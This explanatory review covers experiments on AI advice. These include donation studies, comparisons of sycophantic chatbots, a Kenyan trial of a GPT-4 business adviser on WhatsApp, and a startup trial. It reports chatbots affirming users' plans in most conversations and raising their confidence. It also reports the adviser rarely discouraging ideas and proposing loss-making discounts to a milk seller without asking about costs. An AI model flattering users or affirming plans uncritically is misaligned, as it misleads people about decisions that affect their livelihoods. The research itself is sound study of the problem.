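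Pressing people may have made them doubtful, or doubtful people may have hesitated more and so faced more questions. Some of the doubt may also have been reasonable, since people who used the assistant became more flexible about their careers too. Still, given this finding, an assistant could take the simple precaution of asking a founder only once whether she wants to go ahead. If she isn't ready, it could help her find out what she needs to know.

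### Donations after human and AI advice

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice and no advice. People entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT and some with another participant. The analysis covered 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

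People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. The AI was also more sycophantic, affirming what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer than Cheng and colleagues' use of Reddit comments, because the human advisers here were ordinary participants in live conversations. However, they wrote much less than the AI, about 65 words per conversation compared with 525.

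| | AI advice | Human advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 100 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but AI advice may still have had an effect. The difference between £25.80 and £30.40 is compatible with an effect anywhere from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

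The AI's recommendations help explain why donations changed so little. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the people it was talking to.

Agreement may also have little effect on a choice that someone has nearly made. A person who plans to donate £30 and hears that this is thoughtful will probably donate £30, and a founder who plans to borrow $50,000 and hears that her plan is sound will probably borrow $50,000. An experiment that compared her with a founder who had no advice might find no harm, even if a good critic would have persuaded her to borrow less.

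### Why experiments on sycophancy seem to disagree

Experiments by Cheng, by Rathje, and by Batista and Griffiths showed that affirming chatbots make people surer of themselves, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. These results can all be true, partly because the experiments used different comparisons. Suppose a founder's sales forecast is $20,000 too high when she works alone, $15,000 too high after she talks to an ordinary assistant, and $10,000 too high after she talks to a frank one. Researchers will report that AI helps her if they compare the ordinary assistant with no assistant, and that sycophancy harms her if they compare it with the frank one.

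Of the three earlier studies, only the one by Rathje and colleagues had a group that talked about something unrelated. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot in that study did not change people's political attitudes, though chatbots with special instructions sometimes did.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, too, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident that their first leaning was right, widening the gap in confidence between the two sides by 0.12 standard deviations. But it did not move their choices further apart than deciding alone did. A founder's extra certainty could still matter later if it leads her to skip a test or ignore a bad month.

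How much the chatbot could add also differed. It could calculate the payoffs in many of the economic tasks, whereas a chatbot told about a quarrel gets only one side of it. A founder's questions fall somewhere in between. An assistant can calculate how many coffees she must sell to cover her rent, but its information about her customers may come mostly from her.

Studies of what users want also conflict because they compare different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, but they were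 comparing it with an ordinary chatbot that already agreed with them a good deal. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people rated an ordinary assistant about the same as more sycophantic ones, but felt less respected by one designed to be objective. People seem to like some agreement without wanting ever more of it, so developers may have little reason to make assistants more sycophantic or to make them frank.

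None of these experiments tested founders' forecasts about their own ventures. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings only moments before the chat, and most of their decisions affected no more than a few dollars. A founder may have spent a year on her idea and told her family about it, which could make her harder to correct and quicker to accept agreement. To learn whether an assistant helps such a founder, researchers would have to give it to some business owners and not others, and track how their businesses did.

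## An AI business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a trial of this kind in Kenya. In May 2023 they placed Facebook ads for a short paid survey of business owners. The ads did not mention AI, so they did not especially attract people keen on it. Owners had to complete three surveys before the trial began, which left 640 people. Most sold food or clothes or ran farms. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Average profits were 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $120.

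The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners an AI adviser they could message on WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that owners rarely read such guides, so the guides served as a placebo. Because both groups received some help, they had similar reasons to report good results.

The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4, instructed to act as an expert mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources. For each question, it was supposed to learn about the business, then offer three to five cheap, practical strategies with steps for carrying them out. Owners could type a number to get more detail on a strategy. The instructions did not include asking owners what results they expected, comparing their plans with similar businesses or giving reasons against those plans. The researchers did warn owners that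 the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which parts to use.

In four surveys over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profits for the past week and the past month. The researchers combined these figures into one performance index. About 97% of owners completed all four surveys.

### Gains and losses

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But before the trial ended, the researchers had registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses started in the stronger half of the sample with those whose businesses started in the weaker half. The table shows the estimates in Otis and colleagues' 2024 draft, in standard deviations.

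| Owners | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Stronger half minus weaker half | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

As the researchers revised their analysis, the difference shrank to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and then to "over 0.20" in the published version. According to that version, weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, which could be due to chance.

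The researchers compared the owners in each half with owners in the same half who had received the guides. So the result can't be explained by the fact that weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back, whatever advice they get.

Chance is harder to rule out, since researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by luck. Otis and colleagues had planned three such comparisons, by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. If the adviser had affected everyone equally, three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have had about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. The difference by past performance remained statistically significant after a correction for this. However, the researchers had also registered four versions of their performance index, and the two that used a transformation similar to a logarithm gave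 weaker results. They had good reason to prefer the other two, because that transformation gives too much weight to owners who earned nothing. Another trial would still have to find the same difference before anyone could rely on it.

### Similar advice, different changes

The researchers found little sign that weaker owners received worse advice because they asked worse questions. Among owners who used the adviser, weaker ones sent an average of 19 messages and stronger ones sent 16. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions, and both groups asked about similar topics. The researchers also trained a computer model to predict from owners' messages whether they were in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

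The groups differed more in what they did next. Owners described recent changes to their businesses, and the researchers searched the descriptions for words related to discounts and advertising.

| Share describing discounts or advertising | With the guides | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% (no clear difference) |

Stronger owners with the adviser mentioned AI more often when describing their changes and used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones". The researchers interpret these words as a sign that owners made changes suited to their particular businesses. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

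The researchers conclude that the adviser gave everyone a mixture of good and bad ideas, and that stronger owners had the judgment to choose the good ones. Suppose an owner receives six suggestions, which would change her profits by +15%, +10%, 0%, 0%, −10% and −15%, and follows one of them. Her average result from this same list depends on how she chooses. If she picks at random, she gains nothing. If she recognizes the two good ideas and picks one of them, she gains 12.5%. If she prefers familiar ideas, and the two most familiar are the harmful ones, she loses 12.5%.

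This could also explain why earlier experiments found that AI helped the least skilled workers most. A customer service worker can often send an AI's draft almost unchanged, but a shop owner has to decide which of the AI's ideas to spend money on.

### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The researchers published two full conversations. One was with a milk seller from the weaker half, whose supplier had raised prices. The seller had raised prices too and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included explaining the increase, offering small gifts and introducing flexible prices. When the seller asked about flexible prices, the adviser proposed a free liter for anyone who bought ten, and occasional offers such as "buy one get one free".

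It never asked what the milk cost or what the seller charged. Suppose a liter costs 50 shillings and sells for 60. Ten liters then earn a profit of 100 shillings, but a free eleventh liter costs 50:

profit with the free liter = 10 × 60 − 11 × 50 = 50 shillings

The seller would need twice as many of these sales to earn the same profit. With "buy one get one free", the seller would lose 40 shillings on every pair, however many customers came.

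The seller later tried selling other dairy products, couldn't find a reliable supplier, and reported that customers didn't like them. The adviser recommended surveys and free samples and told the seller not to be discouraged by early setbacks. When the seller wrote that yogurt hadn't worked, the adviser suggested cheese, desserts and workshops on dairy products, without asking why the yogurt had failed.

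The other conversation was with the owner of a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus. This business was in the stronger half. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty program and community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that low- or middle-income customers might not pay for them. The adviser then suggested cheaper local ingredients and smaller portions. Later the owner pointed out that travelers' opinions might not reflect what regular customers wanted.

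This owner tried a special meal, which sold fairly well, and asked whether to replace the whole menu with more expensive dishes. The adviser recommended introducing the new dishes one at a time. Both owners received long lists of general ideas, but the fast-food owner supplied facts that ruled some of them out. The researchers chose these conversations as examples, so they illustrate the explanation rather than test it.

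### Other explanations for the losses

The evidence that discounts and advertising caused the losses is weak. Stronger owners who had the guides described these methods slightly more often than weaker owners who had the adviser, so the methods can't be harmful for everyone. The word search was also crude, because it counted any description containing "free", "offer" or "reduc", which would include free delivery, an offer of repairs and a reduction in debt.

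Nor can the extra discounts and advertising easily account for the size of the losses. The adviser led about 12 more weaker owners in every 100 to describe them. If those 12 owners alone had caused a fall of 10% in the group's average, and had started with average earnings, each would have lost:

10% ÷ 0.12 = 83% of her earnings

That is hard to believe. Perhaps owners who would have offered discounts anyway offered bigger ones, or owners lost money in other ways, such as stocking products nobody wanted.

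Stronger owners may have had more money, better locations or more regular customers, rather than better judgment. Selling cold sodas, for example, requires a refrigerator and enough waiting customers. The researchers did not measure judgment separately, and they acknowledge they don't know whether better choices would have prevented the losses. Stronger owners may also have mentioned AI more often because their businesses were doing well and they gave AI the credit.

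In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues explained the losses differently, arguing that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. They later dropped this explanation after finding that the two groups asked similar questions. But two owners can ask the same question about different problems. "How do I get more customers?" is harder to answer for a shop on an empty street than for one beside a bus terminus. The researchers drew both explanations from the same conversations after seeing the results, so testing them would require a new trial.

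Two months is also a short time. An owner pays for advertising or new stock right away but may have to wait for new customers, so some of the losses could have been investments that paid off later.

### What the trial shows about overconfidence

The surveys had no questions about what sales owners expected or how sure they were. They covered whether owners had set sales targets, but a target is not a forecast. The trial therefore can't show whether the adviser made anyone more or less overconfident, or whether the weaker owners who cut their prices expected too much from the cuts.

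An adviser could find out by asking for a forecast first. If the milk seller expected a free liter to raise bulk sales by 20%, the adviser could reply that bulk sales would have to rise by 100% for the offer to break even. The seller could then drop the offer, or try it for a week and compare the result with the forecast, as founders learn to do in hypothesis-testing training.

The adviser seems to have rarely discouraged people. In the two published conversations, it never advised an owner to drop an idea, and the closest it came was suggesting that the menu be changed gradually. None of its 100 most common types of recommendation was to stop selling a product or close a business. Otis and colleagues did not count how often it opposed a plan, so it may have opposed some in other conversations.

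The trial would also have been a poor test of whether advice to quit was good. Owners who had closed all their businesses reported zero revenue and profit, and the index did not include wages. If an owner closes a shop that earns 5,000 shillings a month and takes a job that pays 15,000, she is 10,000 shillings better off, but the trial would record a drop of 5,000.

To measure effort, the researchers asked owners how well they managed their time, whether they finished planned tasks and whether they worked outside their planned hours. The adviser had no clear effect on these answers after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers did not measure total hours, so they could have missed a moderate change in effort.

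### A trial with 515 startups

Rembrand Koning, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, later worked on an experiment with fast-growing startups around the world. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the results for 515 of them. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practices.

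The experiment therefore tested whether founders who already had AI would benefit from seeing where other companies used it. It did not compare startups with and without AI advice.

| Outcome | Effect of the case studies |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
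| Demand for workers | No change |

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. For example, if 10 of 100 startups earn $20,000 each and the rest earn nothing, an increase to $38,000 for each of those 10 makes average revenue 1.9 times as high, while the other 90 still earn nothing.

These founders wanted less investment but completed more tasks and won more customers, so AI more likely lowered the cost of growth than reduced their ambition. A founder who needs to raise less money also loses less if her forecast turns out to be wrong.

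Kim, Kim and Koning's registration of the experiment, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists changes of direction and survival six months after the program among the planned outcomes. The program began in September 2025 and lasted eight weeks, so the working paper of March 2026 was too early to report six-month survival. The planned outcomes do not include founders' sales forecasts or their confidence in those forecasts.

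A trial in Uganda was due to finish in November 2026. Anderson (2026), *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, the trial's registration, lists business practices, sales and profits as the main outcomes. No published trial of an AI business adviser appears to have both compared owners' forecasts with their results and tracked closures and effort.

### What a stronger adviser could change

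GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the version used in Kenya had no up-to-date information. Today's leading models are far more capable and can look up current prices and work through an owner's accounts. The best AI forecasting systems roughly match superforecasters. When the fast-food owner asked how many customers a new menu might gain or lose, GPT-4 replied that this was hard to quantify without data. A current assistant could ask for the sales records and estimate a range.

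Better models should make fewer harmful suggestions, which would help weaker owners most if their losses came from choosing badly among the suggestions. A model given the price of milk could easily calculate that the free liter halves the profit. But the owner would still have to supply facts that aren't in any record, such as why customers disliked the yogurt. Greater ability also doesn't remove the tendency to affirm users, which Conlon and Schwardmann found in every model they tested.

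If weaker owners lost money because they lacked capital or customers, better advice might help them less. The startups all had leading models from 2025, yet the gains from the case studies went mainly to the most successful ones. A new trial in Kenya would also need a different comparison, because many owners without the adviser could now use another capable assistant. Even in 2023, 36% of the owners said they used ChatGPT at least once a week.

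David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser cost only a few dollars per person, and that adding human coaches might help owners use its advice. A cheaper change would be for the adviser to ask about costs and customers, recommend one change instead of listing five, and give the sales figure at which the owner should abandon it. Researchers could randomly give some owners this version and others the original to test whether choosing from the list had hurt the weaker businesses.
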